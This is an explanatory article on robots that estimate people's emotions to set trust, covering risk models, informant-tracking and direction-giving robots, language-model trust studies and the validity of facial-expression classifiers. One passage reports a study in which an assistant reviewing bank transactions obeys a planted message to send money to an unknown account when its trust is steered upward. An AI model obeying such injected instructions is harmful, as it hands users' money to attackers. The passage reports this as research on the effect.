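# Robots that read people's emotions to decide whom to trust

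## What does it mean for a robot to trust a person, and where do feelings come in?

An embodied assistant is an AI system with a physical body, such as a home, care or service robot, that helps people and can act on its surroundings. These machines usually have cameras and microphones, and some run software that estimates what a person nearby feels, which engineers call affect recognition. Affect is a broad term for feeling states and includes emotions, moods and stress. Wagner and Briscoe (2017), in *Psychological Modeling of Humans by Assistive Robots*, distinguish emotions from moods by whether the feeling is about something in particular. For example, someone may be angry at a colleague, and when the anger fades, a bad mood may remain that isn't directed at anyone.

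A robot can use an estimate of a person's feelings to choose a kind reply. Some research systems use it to set how far the robot relies on the person, such as whether to accept a statement as true or carry out an instruction. The software must first infer a feeling from a signal, such as a raised voice, and then infer from that feeling how trustworthy the person is. Either inference can fail even if the other is right, so evidence that a robot can read feelings does not show that it can tell whom to rely on.

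### The robot as trustor

In most definitions of trust, one party is at risk, and how badly things turn out depends on what another party does. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, turned this idea into something a program can compute. They call the party who relies the trustor and the party relied on the trustee. Trust is the trustor's belief, having put something at risk, that the trustee will act in a way that lowers the risk.

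Their example is the trust fall, a game in which one player leans back and the other is supposed to catch them. The leaner moves first and could choose to stay upright instead. Whether leaning is sensible depends on the catcher's strength and willingness, on the leaner's condition (a bad back would make a fall more harmful), and on the ground, since falling onto grass does less harm than falling onto broken glass. The risk of leaning is the loss from a fall multiplied by the probability that the catcher lets it happen, R = L × p, summed over the ways in which things can go wrong. The trustor then compares R with θ, a number representing its aversion to that kind of risk at that moment.

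Most research on trust between people and robots asks what makes a person trust the machine. Wagner and colleagues also wanted methods for a robot to work out whom it should trust, but the experiments in their article, with more than 2,168 participants, focused on people deciding whether to follow a robot during an emergency evacuation. A robot's trust in a person is called artificial trust. The field is small but active. Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 144* (2026) is an interview with one of its researchers, Samuele Vinanzi of Sheffield Hallam University, on how robots can tell whether to trust or distrust people.

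Some sociologists would deny that a robot can trust anyone. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) set out this objection in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, though they mainly discuss people's trust in robots. Trust between two humans is mutual, exposes the trustor to betrayal, and entitles each side to make claims on the other. They also draw on the philosopher Lars Hertzberg's distinction between relying on someone, which leaves me the judge of his actions, and trusting him, which makes him the judge of mine. By that standard, a robot that keeps a score on a person relies on the person but never trusts. The objection is fair, and the simplest response is to define a robot's trust more thinly, as reliance under risk. The sociologists' condition about betrayal fits a robot's trust in a person better than a person's trust in a robot, because a person can lie to a robot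 for gain, while a robot can disappoint its owner but cannot, strictly speaking, betray anyone.

The definition also has to account for who bears the risk. In the trust fall, the trustor does. But a robot in someone's flat has little of its own to lose, and if it relies on the wrong person, the harm falls on whoever lives there.

### A request at night

Suppose an elderly man lives with a care robot that controls the lock on his medicine cabinet. Late one night, his daughter says he needs his tablets now and tells the robot to open the cabinet. She is talking fast, her voice is high and her hands are shaking.

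The scene is invented, but its parts exist. Wagner and Briscoe describe a research robot that fetched medication and water for older adults when they pressed a button on a smartphone. In March, the Qianhai Authority (2026) announced a volunteer station in a Shenzhen park where robots take bandages out of a first-aid kit for visitors. In July, the company Zuowei presented two humanoid carers that pour water and help with personal hygiene, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua company unveils humanoid caregiving robots* (2026).

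The robot may need to judge three things about the daughter, and it is easy to run them together:

- Whether she is competent. She may be quite sincere and still have the wrong box in mind, or twice the right dose. The same issue arises when a stranger gives a robot directions: are they correct?
- Whether she is honest. Her claim that her father needs the tablets could be false. So could her claim to be his daughter.
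- Whether she is safe to obey now. A capable and truthful woman may be confused from lack of sleep, or acting under threat from somebody in the hallway, or about to swallow the tablets herself.

Researchers often divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. Wacquez and colleagues use this division to sort the ways a robot can let a person down. Ability corresponds to competence, and integrity to honesty. Benevolence is not enough to make an order safe to obey, because a daughter who loves her father may still be confused or under duress. Wagner and Briscoe point out that a patient's illness can impair judgement. They also expect assistive robots to need a way to recognise deception, which is a different problem from impaired judgement and requires different evidence.

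A trust score, the number or label a robot uses to represent how far to rely on someone, can hide the reason for doubt, which the robot needs to decide what to do. If the doubt concerns competence, the robot can read out the medicine label and the prescribed dose. If it concerns honesty, the robot can ask the father. If it concerns coercion, questioning the daughter aloud may make matters worse, and quietly calling somebody outside the flat would be better.

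### From signal to action

A robot that lets feelings influence trust has to go through three steps.

1. Signal to affect. The microphone and camera record fast speech, high pitch and shaking hands, and the software outputs "agitated".
2. Affect to trust score. A rule or a trained model turns "agitated" into a score, say 0.4 where a calm voice would have produced 0.8.
3. Trust score to action. The robot weighs the score against what is at stake, and then opens the cabinet, refuses, asks a question or calls for help.

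The software may output two numbers instead of a word such as "agitated": valence, which is how pleasant the state feels, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. (Some schemes add more numbers; *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* mentions one that includes dominance.) The daughter would score low on valence and high on arousal. But she could score that way whether she was afraid for her father or furious at him, so the robot cannot tell from these two numbers whether it should hurry or be worried.

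Each step can fail on its own. The daughter may only have run up four flights of stairs in the cold, in which case the signal-to-affect step has failed. Or she may be agitated because her father has chest pain. The reading is then correct, but the robot is wrong to lower its trust in her from 0.8 to 0.4, since a reliable daughter would be agitated too. Even if the reading is correct and the score is sensible, the robot can act wrongly by treating 0.4 as grounds for refusal when refusal could kill her father.

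The risk formula helps to show why the choice of action is a separate matter. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that opening the cabinet to someone who will misuse the drugs causes 100 units of harm, and refusing someone with a genuine need causes 20. If p is the probability of misuse, the average harm is 100p from opening and 20(1 − p) from refusing, so the robot does less harm by opening whenever p is below one in six. If a wrongful refusal instead causes 100 units of harm, as might be right for a suspected heart attack, the threshold rises to one in two, although nothing about the daughter's face or voice has changed. In the scheme of Wagner and colleagues, the no-trust action carries no risk because a player who stays upright cannot fall, but in a sickroom refusing to trust someone can also cause harm.

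### Three tests of a reading

Checking an affect reading requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to score it against, but nobody can look up what a person feels. One candidate is the person's own report. Another, widely used, is agreement among onlookers, but it has a serious flaw because onlookers can agree on an emotion the person doesn't feel. *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, a paper on the face images that researchers show to their subjects, observes that most of the faces are posed. There was no inner emotion to compare the expressions with, and researchers validated the images mainly by checking that viewers agreed on a label. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* describes the same practice, in which an expression counts as anger if most people label it "anger".

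Software that scores well against such labels has learned how onlookers label a face, which may not match what the person feels. Commercial products have this problem too. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor* is a pilot test of one such program in which participants posed their expressions. The paper acknowledges that this may overestimate how well the program would perform in a clinic, where people sometimes mask pain or anxiety.

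The Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* summarises a review by Barrett and colleagues of research on facial movements. The review provides three tests that can be run once there is a ground truth.

Reliability is how often the signal appears when the state is present. If frightened people raised their voices only one time in four, the robot could infer very little from a level voice about whether the daughter was afraid.

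Specificity is the extent to which the signal occurs with that state and not with others. Hands shake from fear, but they also shake from cold, too much coffee or Parkinson's disease. A signal can be highly reliable and still have poor specificity. If every frightened person trembled and so did half of everyone else, trembling would be weak evidence of fear.

The remaining test is generalisation, or whether the link holds for new people and places. A program may do well on young volunteers under studio lights and badly on a woman of sixty in a dim corridor. Culture also matters. In one finding the summary mentions, Trobriand Islanders took the supposed face of fear to signal an intention to attack. This disagreement is a serious problem for a robot that sets trust by faces, because the robot should help a frightened person but be cautious around someone who intends to attack.

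The summary also lists validity as a criterion, which again raises the question of ground truth, and it reports that the evidence on faces does not seem to meet any of the four criteria. This finding applies to the step from signal to affect. The step from affect to trust needs the same tests, but its ground truth is what the person went on to do. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling* finds little existing evidence that emotional expressions predict behaviour.

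### What is on sale in 2026

Companies are selling robots with emotion recognition despite these difficulties. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm IDC who calls emotional value an important competitive advantage for companion robots. UBTECH, a Shenzhen company, launched its U1 series of lifelike humanoids on 30 June 2026, at prices from 119,800 yuan. In its launch release, UBTECH (2026) reports 13,361 orders and claims that the robot's language model recognises more than 20 fine-grained emotional states with an accuracy above 90%. The U1 has cameras in its eyes, sensors in its chest and microphones, according to AFP's *Chinese Company Rolls Out Hyper-Realistic Humanoid Robots for Companionship* (2026). KrASIA's *UBTech's UWorld U1 tests demand for humanoid robots at home* explains that the robot is also designed to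 follow changes in a user's emotions over a long relationship.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret because the release gives no test data, no description of the people tested and no ground truth. Its significance depends on the base rate, meaning how common each state was in the test. If the 20 states were equally common, guessing would score 5% and 90% would be a remarkable result. But if nine clips in ten showed a neutral face, a program that always answered "neutral" would also score 90%. Li and colleagues and KrASIA repeat the company's figure, but neither adds an independent test. Even a well-founded 90% would describe only the signal-to-affect step.

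Public buyers also include the Guangxi region in southern China, which bought 35 Fubao KZ100 robots and placed them in welfare homes and community elder-care centres, according to Economic Information Daily's *机器人产业掘金“情绪经济”* (2026), an article on the "emotion economy" in robotics. The KZ100 is supposed to recognise anxiety and talk the person through it. In the same article, Cong Dachao, who directs home-robot strategy at the appliance maker Haier, names understanding emotion as one of the core weaknesses of companion robots, along with memory and reasoning. Haier itself sells a companion robot that reminds people to take their medicine and alerts the family after a fall.

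Robots that read emotions mostly use the reading to choose a response. Liu (2025), reporting from a robot fair in Beijing, describes companion robots that identify a person's emotion and then select the most suitable expression to display. XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes An'an, a mechanical panda cub that turns towards a nursing-home resident after a loud bang and asks whether the noise frightened her. If the robot has misread her, it has only offered kindness she didn't need.

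Makers market emotion recognition widely, but none of these accounts describes a robot that uses it to decide whether to believe a person, obey an order or hand something over. UBTECH's release lists elder care and psychological support among the U1's uses but doesn't mention deciding whom to trust. A company could use emotion recognition this way without announcing it.

The closest example to a robot judging a person is at a community centre in Hefei, in eastern China. The robot analyses older people's faces, eyes and small body movements, along with physiological signals, and writes a report on the person's mental state, according to Xinhua's *From smart sensors to AI robots, technology transforming China's elderly care* (2026). People who read the report may act on it, but the robot does not.

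## How does a robot work out how far to trust someone?

A robot can judge people by their past behaviour or by how they come across now. Researchers have built robots that do each, and since 2025 several projects have used a language model to make a robot's decisions about people. Whatever the method, the robot first has to recognise that trust matters to the decision it faces.

### When a decision calls for trust

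Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Recognizing Situations that Demand Trust*, devised a test for this. It works on an outcome matrix, a table from game theory that lists what each party gains or loses under every combination of their actions. Wagner and Robinette, in *Towards Robots that Trust*, illustrate the test with an investment. An investor has 10 units of money. If he hands them to a partner they triple, and the partner then either returns half of the 30 or keeps it all. So the investor ends up with 15 or 0 if he invests, and with 10 if he doesn't. The situation calls for trust if it meets four conditions:

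1. The partner does not act first. If the investor could already see what the partner had done, he would have nothing left to trust.
2. If the investor hands over the money, his result depends on the partner. The gap between 15 and 0 must also exceed a set minimum, because very small risks rarely affect a decision.
3. If he keeps the money, his result does not depend on the partner. He has 10 either way.
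4. He does best if the partner repays him, less well if he never invests, and worst if the partner cheats him (15 > 10 > 0).

These conditions describe the situation but not what the partner is like. Wagner and Robinette add a fifth condition, that the investor must think the partner is likely enough to pay. They expect the threshold to vary between investors. An investor who cared only about his average return would need p, the probability that the partner pays, to be above two-thirds, because 15p must be more than 10.

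To compare the test with people's judgments, Wagner and Robinette had 128 people online each read twelve short stories about two characters, Alice and Bob, and say whether a character's decision showed trust. Overall, 77.4% of the answers matched the test. Agreement was about 93% for stories that met the test's conditions but only 66% for stories that didn't. It was lowest, at 36%, for stories in which the outcome depended entirely on the other person, whatever the first one chose, and was better if that person performed well. Under the test, these stories don't show trust because the first person has no safe way to decline, but most readers thought they did.

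Similarly, in the medicine cabinet case, refusing the daughter is not safe either, so the third condition fails. A robot applying the test strictly would conclude that the decision doesn't call for trust, though most people would say it depends almost entirely on trust.

Even where the test works, the fifth condition needs a probability. Wagner (2012), in *Developing Robots that Recognize when they are being Trusted*, estimated it from the partner's appearance. A small humanoid robot called Nao played an investment game against ten partners, all of them the experimenter in different costumes. The program grouped partners by how they had played, learned which visible features (uniform colour, badge, headgear, hair colour, beard) went with which group, and used those features to predict what the next partner would do. The partners in green resembled doctors and always returned four chips. Those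 in brown resembled firefighters and adjusted their returns to what the robot invested. Uniform colour predicted behaviour because the experimenter had set up the game that way, and it may not do so outside the laboratory.

### Keeping a record of who was right

A robot that meets the same people repeatedly can judge them by what they did last time. Samuele Vinanzi, the researcher in the Robohub interview, built such a robot with three colleagues and described it in *Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019). They modelled it on an experiment that the psychologist Vanderbilt and two co-workers ran with 90 children aged three, four and five. The children watched a video of an adult advising another adult on which of two boxes hid a sticker. Some advisers were "helpers" who always pointed to the right box, and others were "trickers" who always pointed to the wrong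 one. The same adviser then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from trickers. Vanderbilt attributed this to theory of mind, the ability to understand that other people have beliefs and intentions different from one's own.

In the robot version, a humanoid called Pepper sits at a table marked with two positions, *a* and *b*. A person places a sticker on one of them and tells Pepper where to look. For the first six rounds, Pepper follows the advice blindly, checks whether the sticker is there, and stores the result. The person uses each position three times.

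Pepper then builds a Bayesian network for that person, which is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what, with a table of probabilities for each variable. There are four variables, and each can be *a* or *b*:

- X<sub>I</sub>, where the informant believes the sticker is
- Y<sub>I</sub>, where the informant points
- X<sub>R</sub>, where the robot believes the sticker is
- Y<sub>R</sub>, where the robot looks

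The informant's belief influences where they point. Where the robot looks depends on its own belief and on where the informant points. Pepper keeps a separate network for each person and uses face recognition to pick the right one.

The program learns by counting. If an informant has chosen *a* N<sub>a</sub> times and *b* N<sub>b</sub> times, the estimated probability of *a* is N<sub>a</sub> / (N<sub>a</sub> + N<sub>b</sub>). For a variable with an arrow coming in, the program also takes the influencing variable into account. For example, it learns how often this person points to *a* while believing the sticker is in *b*. Each round adds another episode to the count.

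The researchers could switch the robot between two ways of recording a wrong tip. With a "mature" theory of mind, it records that the informant believed one thing but pointed to the other. With an "immature" one, it records that the informant believed whatever they pointed to, so it never records deception.

When a helper pointed to *a*, the mature and immature versions both set the probability of looking in *a* at 0.65 and followed the advice. When a tricker pointed to *a*, the mature version set that probability at only 0.35, looked in *b* and found the sticker. The immature version kept it at 0.65 and fell for the trick. This reproduces the difference between the five-year-olds and the younger children, though the researchers had built that difference into the recording rule.

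To express the robot's trust as one number, T, Vinanzi and colleagues suppose that the sticker is in *a* and compute the probability p that the informant would say so. This probability is 0.75 for a network trained on thousands of helpful rounds and 0.25 for one trained on thousands of misleading rounds. They rescale this range to run from −1 to +1, which gives T = 4p − 2. After six helpful rounds, p is 0.62, so T is 0.48, about halfway to complete trust. After six misleading rounds, T is −0.48.

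Pepper changes its behaviour towards someone when T changes sign, which happens when misleading rounds outnumber helpful ones. After six helpful rounds, a person would have to mislead Pepper seven times before it stopped following their advice. That is reasonable when only stickers are at stake. But T doesn't depend on the stakes, so someone could be truthful about small things for a week and Pepper would still trust them when they lied about something expensive.

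Two other features of the game make the robot's task easier than it would be in a home. Pepper can check every tip immediately by looking at the table, whereas a care robot may never find out whether the tablets were needed. The game also has only two places to look, so the robot can do the opposite of what a consistent liar says, which makes the liar as useful as a consistent helper. In a home, a robot couldn't work out the right dose just from knowing that someone was lying about it.

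Vinanzi and colleagues included the informant's belief in the network so that the robot could distinguish trickery from innocent error, but the mature version records misleading advice as deception. This does no harm in the game, where the informants have just placed the sticker themselves and cannot be mistaken about where it is. In a flat, the robot would confuse competence with honesty, recording a neighbour as a liar for misremembering where the keys are.

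Pepper uses the face only to identify the person and never estimates what anyone feels, so a helper with shaking hands builds up the same record as a calm one.

The robot has no record of a stranger's behavior, so it relies on its memories of other people. The program first gives each remembered episode an importance value, v = |I − H| / (Δt + 1), where I is how surprising the episode was, H is the average surprise across everything that informant did, and Δt is the time since the episode. A false tip after nine correct ones had a probability of one in ten, so its surprise is about 3.3 bits, far more than that of any of the correct tips. The program keeps three copies of each of the most important episodes and one copy of each ordinary one, and it deletes those whose value has fallen to 0.005 or less. It then draws five of the remaining episodes, adds a mirror image of each so that neither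 box has an advantage, and trains a network for the stranger on these ten.

In simulations, Vinanzi and colleagues gave the robot different pasts and then had it meet somebody new:

| People the robot had known | Average starting trust in a stranger (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|
| 8 helpers, 0 trickers | 0.53 |
| 6 helpers, 2 trickers | 0.19 |
| 4 helpers, 4 trickers | −0.01 |
| 2 helpers, 6 trickers | −0.24 |
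| 0 helpers, 8 trickers | −0.53 |

Two trickers among eight acquaintances cut the robot's starting trust in a stranger by nearly two-thirds. The researchers compare this to an infant learning from the quality of its care whether the world is safe. The stranger's starting score therefore depends on how other people behaved, although the robot will revise it as it gains experience of the stranger.

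### Judging a stranger by the way they speak

A robot looking for the kitchen in an unfamiliar building may meet each passer-by only once. In *Can a Robot Trust You?*, Dorbala, Srinivasan and Bera (2020) designed a robot that asks people for directions and uses their speech to decide how much to rely on their answers. They reasoned that being asked for directions can make people anxious, and that anxious people give vague or mistaken directions.

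The program first turns the answer into a list of moves, so "take the second left" becomes "straight, left". It then checks for three signs of doubt and lowers the score of the moves they affect. Dorbala and colleagues based the factors on earlier research on speech.

| Sign of doubt | Example | Score multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitation | a pause, or "err" | 0.5 |
| Self-correction | "a right, I mean a left" | 0.75 |
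| Uncertain wording | "probably", "might", "I think" | 0.5 |

The human trust metric, τ<sub>h</sub>, is the average score across all the moves. If someone gives three moves and hesitates only over the last, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83.

Suppose a man who stutters has worked in the building for years and gives correct directions. If the program counts his blocks as hesitation and his restarts as self-correction throughout, he scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A fluent visitor who confuses two corridors and sends the robot the wrong way scores 1.0. The robot has more than two and a half times as much confidence in the visitor because the calculation doesn't take into account where the kitchen is. A practised liar would also score 1.0 (whether emotional cues can expose lies is a separate question).

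The program has processed both men's speech correctly. Its mistake is in the second inference, where it treats fluency as a sign that a speaker knows the way.

The robot trust metric, τ<sub>r</sub>, is the robot's general readiness to rely on the people around it. The robot learns this number by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Whenever it reaches a junction or meets a person, it picks an action (turn, go on, or ask) and one of ten levels of τ<sub>r</sub>. Dorbala and colleagues expected the best level to differ between places. A gullible robot would waste less time in an office, where most people know the layout, while a sceptical one would do better in a shopping mall full of visitors. They define the scale inconsistently: a low τ<sub>r</sub> makes the robot sceptical in the main text but gullible in the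 caption to their overview diagram.

The researchers arrived at the reward by trial and error. A heavy penalty for failing to ask made the robot do nothing but ask. After they added a penalty for asking when nobody was there, it asked sensibly but ignored the answers. A large bonus for following directions made it follow everybody. The final version also rewards the robot for matching its trust, τ<sub>r</sub>, to the speaker's confidence, τ<sub>h</sub>. If the robot follows a direction and the two are equal, it earns a bonus, and otherwise it loses an amount proportional to the gap |τ<sub>h</sub> − τ<sub>r</sub>|. With a weight of 1, a robot that set its trust at 0.8 when following the man with the stutter would lose 0.425.

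The robot earns the part of the reward that sets the trust metric by matching its trust to how confident people sound, whether or not they turn out to be right. Other parts of the reward depend on reaching the target and avoiding detours. In simulation, τ<sub>r</sub> settled near 0.5, which Dorbala and colleagues identify as the average τ<sub>h</sub> of the simulated people. This shows that the training worked as intended, but it is not evidence that 0.5 was the right amount to trust anyone, since the reward would have pulled τ<sub>r</sub> towards the average even if the most confident people had been the most mistaken.

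The simulated people don't speak, so the program gives each of them a confidence score, τ<sub>h</sub>, based on how close they are to the goal. The scores follow a bell curve centred on the goal, so somebody one standard deviation away gets about 61% of the peak confidence, and somebody two away gets about 14%. Presumably, people near the goal know where it is and sound as if they do. Some simulated people have the goal in slightly the wrong place, which adds errors, but none of them bluffs or hesitates. The simulation therefore assumes that people who sound sure are more likely to be right, so it can't test whether that's true. The results also compare the trained robot only with one that acts at random, so they don't show whether scoring people's confidence works better than believing everyone.

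Dorbala and colleagues tested the sceptical and gullible versions of the robot with real people, which could have settled this. They ran two laboratory experiments, asking people to give trustworthy directions in one and untrustworthy directions in the other. They report no success rates in the paper and refer readers to a video and a website. They acknowledge that noisy audio can lead to a wrong trust value, and they planned to add gait, gesture and estimates of valence and arousal. More sensors might detect nervousness better, but they would not make it a better sign that someone doesn't know the way.

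### When a language model makes the judgement

Like the robots above, the simulated robot in *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) follows rules that a person can read and check. It has to decide whether to carry out risky commands. Its refusal threshold is τ = τ<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>(1 − trust) + c<sub>2</sub>(1 − v), where τ<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, v is the person's valence, and "trust" is the person's predicted trust in the robot, not the robot's trust in the person. If c<sub>2</sub> were 0.4 and trust were complete, a fall in valence from 0.9 to 0.4 would raise the threshold from 0.54 to 0.74.

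Kuzmenko and Shvai explain that a higher threshold makes refusal more likely. Yet one of their simple comparison robots refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds its threshold, so a higher threshold would make it less likely to refuse. A reader can spot this apparent contradiction by checking the formula, but there may be no formula or number to check when a language model makes the decision.

A language model can trust people to different degrees without ever stating a score. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) inferred trust from models' recommendations. Over 43,200 simulations, they varied the description of a person and had five models from OpenAI and Google decide, for example, how much to lend a business owner or how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. More hours with the babysitter imply more trust. Describing a senior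 manager as highly competent instead of incompetent raised the models' ratings by 3.58 points on average, compared with 1.57 points for human participants. The models also reacted more strongly than people did to honesty and kindness. They often reacted to age, gender and religion too, a bias that has consequences for robots.

Two studies from 2026 looked for this trust inside the models. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found that the internal activity of three small models could be used to tell whether people found a text trustworthy. The signal was most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and a sense of one's own accountability. This finding is about trust in texts, not in a user giving orders.

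In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) define an assistant as trusting its user when it acts on a claim it cannot verify, such as a claimed qualification. An assistant that distrusts the user may still find a way to help that doesn't rely on the claim. The researchers built 2,000 conversations, each with two possible helpful replies, only one of which relied on the user's word. From 1,800 of these, they learned a set of numbers, v, to add to a model's internal activity, h. The change is h → h + αv, where α sets its strength and direction. In all six models they tested, a positive α produced more trusting replies and a negative α more distrustful ones.

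The change also affected actions. In one example, an assistant reviewing bank transactions found a planted message telling it to send money to an unknown account. With α at +2, it sent the money; with α at −2, it refused and completed the user's original task. So a model's level of trust can shift and change what it does without any trust score appearing in its output. Lasnier and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that trust has a single direction inside the model, separate from related traits. They worked only with text and did not test whether an emotional description of the user would have the same effect.

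In robots, such descriptions often reach the language model through its prompt, the text it is given to work from. The humanoid in *Bridging Speech, Emotion, and Motion* (2026) runs one program that recognises emotion in speech and another that locates faces, and puts the results into prompt templates for a vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. The social robot in *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) adjusts its replies to the emotion in a speaker's words and face. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), the robot approaches people so that they can throw things away. Its prompt has a model study a person's body language and answer in a fixed pattern, with the body language first, then the word "showing", then what the body language means. This pattern leaves no obvious way to answer that the posture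 shows nothing in particular.

The clearest account of the mechanism comes from Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*. Forty people assembled bags of sweets with a service robot that brought the materials. On some deliveries the robot deliberately stopped too far away. It then went through these steps:

1. It recorded the person's reaction during its announcement and for five seconds afterwards.
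2. It sent the clip to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked for one or two sentences on the emotions the person was expressing.
3. It pasted the answer, under the label "Context", into a second prompt that asked the model to adapt a standard apology.
4. It spoke the new apology when it brought the items again.

One participant had crossed arms and a slight frown. The model described displeasure and a lack of enthusiasm, and the robot apologised for a "significant delay". Another was laughing, and the robot complimented her on her laugh. The program generated each reply directly from the model's description, without computing a value for annoyance or comparing one with a threshold.

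Hong and colleagues also compared the descriptions with what people said they felt. The average similarity was 0.693, where 1 means identical in meaning. In an earlier study of a different task, the similarity to onlookers' descriptions was 0.860. These scores are hard to interpret, because older software that produced only lists such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" averaged 0.771 against the onlookers' descriptions. Still, the gap is consistent with the concern that such a model learns how people appear to others rather than how they feel. In this task, a misreading leads to little more than an odd apology, and 31 of the 40 participants preferred the robot that adapted.

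The same kind of sentence could go into a prompt about whether to obey. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives a language model a description of the robot and the scene, followed by fields for the source of the instruction, the situation and the instruction itself. It has no field for emotion, but a sentence about emotion would fit under "situation". For the daughter at the medicine cabinet, a first model might write that she "appears agitated and evasive". The program would add this below the note that it is late at night, and a second model would decide whether to open the cabinet, ask a question or refuse.

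That chain contains no 0.4 that an engineer could find and question. The second model receives a guess about the daughter's feelings in the same form as the time of day, with nothing to mark it as less certain. The first model is supposed to describe her emotions, but the word "evasive", unlike "agitated", also suggests that she has something to hide. Its sentence therefore combines an inference about her feelings with one about her honesty, and an engineer would have to separate the two before testing each.

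A robot could also treat people differently without considering their feelings. *LUDIUS* (2026) is a test of household robots in which the right behaviour depends on who is asking. The robot must not show a delivery person around the house or tell him about the residents, however relaxed he seems, and it must not tell one resident's secret to the person that resident is keeping it from.

Some systems don't even produce a sentence about the person's emotion. *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 10,000 short recordings of people in everyday situations, each paired with a suitable action for a robot. For example, if someone coughs over a meal, the robot should bring water. The model predicts the action directly from the person's face, posture and voice. The people who labelled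 the recordings also wrote down what they thought each person felt or needed, but Gu and colleagues kept those notes as background data and did not train the model to produce them.

None of these robots reads people's emotions to decide whom to believe or obey. If a model trained like the one by Gu and colleagues did so, its output would be an action, such as "open the cabinet" or "call the nurse", and an engineer would have to run further experiments to find out whether the daughter's shaking hands had affected its choice.

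## Can a face or a voice show what a person feels?

Any robot that takes the daughter's agitation into account, through a trust score or a sentence in a prompt, needs software that can detect it. Much of this software analyzes faces. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how much a face reveals, and the software's makers have mostly relied on the view that it reveals more.

### From video to label

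Programs that classify facial expressions generally work in three stages, as Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) explain in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*. The program first finds a face and tracks it from frame to frame. It then locates landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and follows their movement. Finally, it gives the pattern a label such as "anger", or a position on a scale such as valence.

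Some programs describe the movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers the visible movements that facial muscles can make. Each numbered movement is an action unit. Raising the inner ends of the eyebrows is action unit 1, for example, and lowering the brows is action unit 4. The system describes the face and takes no position on what the person feels. A separate convention links combinations of action units to emotions. The review that Barrett and colleagues wrote for the Association for Psychological Science in 2019 sets out the usual combinations, some of which have variants:

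| Emotion | Expected action units | What an onlooker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | lowered brows, raised upper lids, tightened lids and lips |
| Disgust | 10 | raised upper lip |
| Fear | 1, 2, 5 | raised brows and upper lids |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | raised cheeks, lip corners pulled up |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15, 17 | knitted brows, lip corners pulled down, raised chin |
| Surprise | 1, 2, 5, 26 | raised brows and upper lids, dropped jaw |

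In this version, only the dropped jaw separates surprise from fear, so a program that misses it, as programs sometimes do, can confuse the two. The best programs agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. Barrett and colleagues report that accuracy fell below 83% in a 2017 contest on less controlled images. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed movements and false detections, was below 0.65.

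Other programs skip the action units and learn labels directly from pixels. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used a network of this kind in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. It takes in up to a second of video at six frames per second and produces 30 numbers, one for each label. They trained it on 247,292 YouTube clips, for which English speakers in India had ticked every label that seemed to fit each face. Training moves each number towards the proportion of raters who ticked that label. An output of 0.8 for anger therefore predicts that eight raters in ten would call the face angry, not that the person has an 80% chance of being angry. The raters gave 342,546 ratings, fewer than one and a half per clip, so for most clips the proportion came from one person's opinion.

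A program that scores every frame must also combine the scores into one answer. Dupré and colleagues converted each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), added up the odds for each emotion over the whole clip, and took the emotion with the highest total. The choice of rule can change the answer. In a made-up example, nine frames give sadness 0.6 and anger 0.4, and a tenth gives sadness 0.05 and anger 0.95. Averaging the probabilities makes the answer sadness, by 0.545 to 0.455, but summing the odds makes it anger, by about 25 to 14, because the tenth frame alone adds 19 to anger's total. At 25 frames per second, a twitch lasting 0.04 seconds would have decided the label.

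### What the labels record

*Faking It Isn't Making It* separates three questions that researchers have often treated as one: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately others read the feeling, and how others respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. The YouTube labels show only how a face looks to others, because nobody asked the people in the clips what they felt.

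Other collections have different labels with similar limits. For posed faces, the label is usually the emotion the researchers asked for. The spontaneous faces in the test by Dupré and colleagues were those of students watching scenes from films and television, and the people who built the database decided which emotion each reaction showed.

Onlookers also agree with each other more when they have few answers to choose from, an effect Barrett (2022) examines in *Context Reconsidered*. In a major meta-analysis, which statistically pooled earlier studies, 95% of the studies had people match faces to words from a short list or do something equivalent. Western participants made the expected choice about 85% of the time, and participants from cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. When researchers let people answer freely, their answers varied more. People may attribute a scowl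 to sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone. A classifier with seven possible outputs also chooses from a short list, so it will label a scowl of concentration as one of those seven.

Barrett's best-known example is a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after she beat her sister at the 2008 US Open.

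### How often people make the expected face

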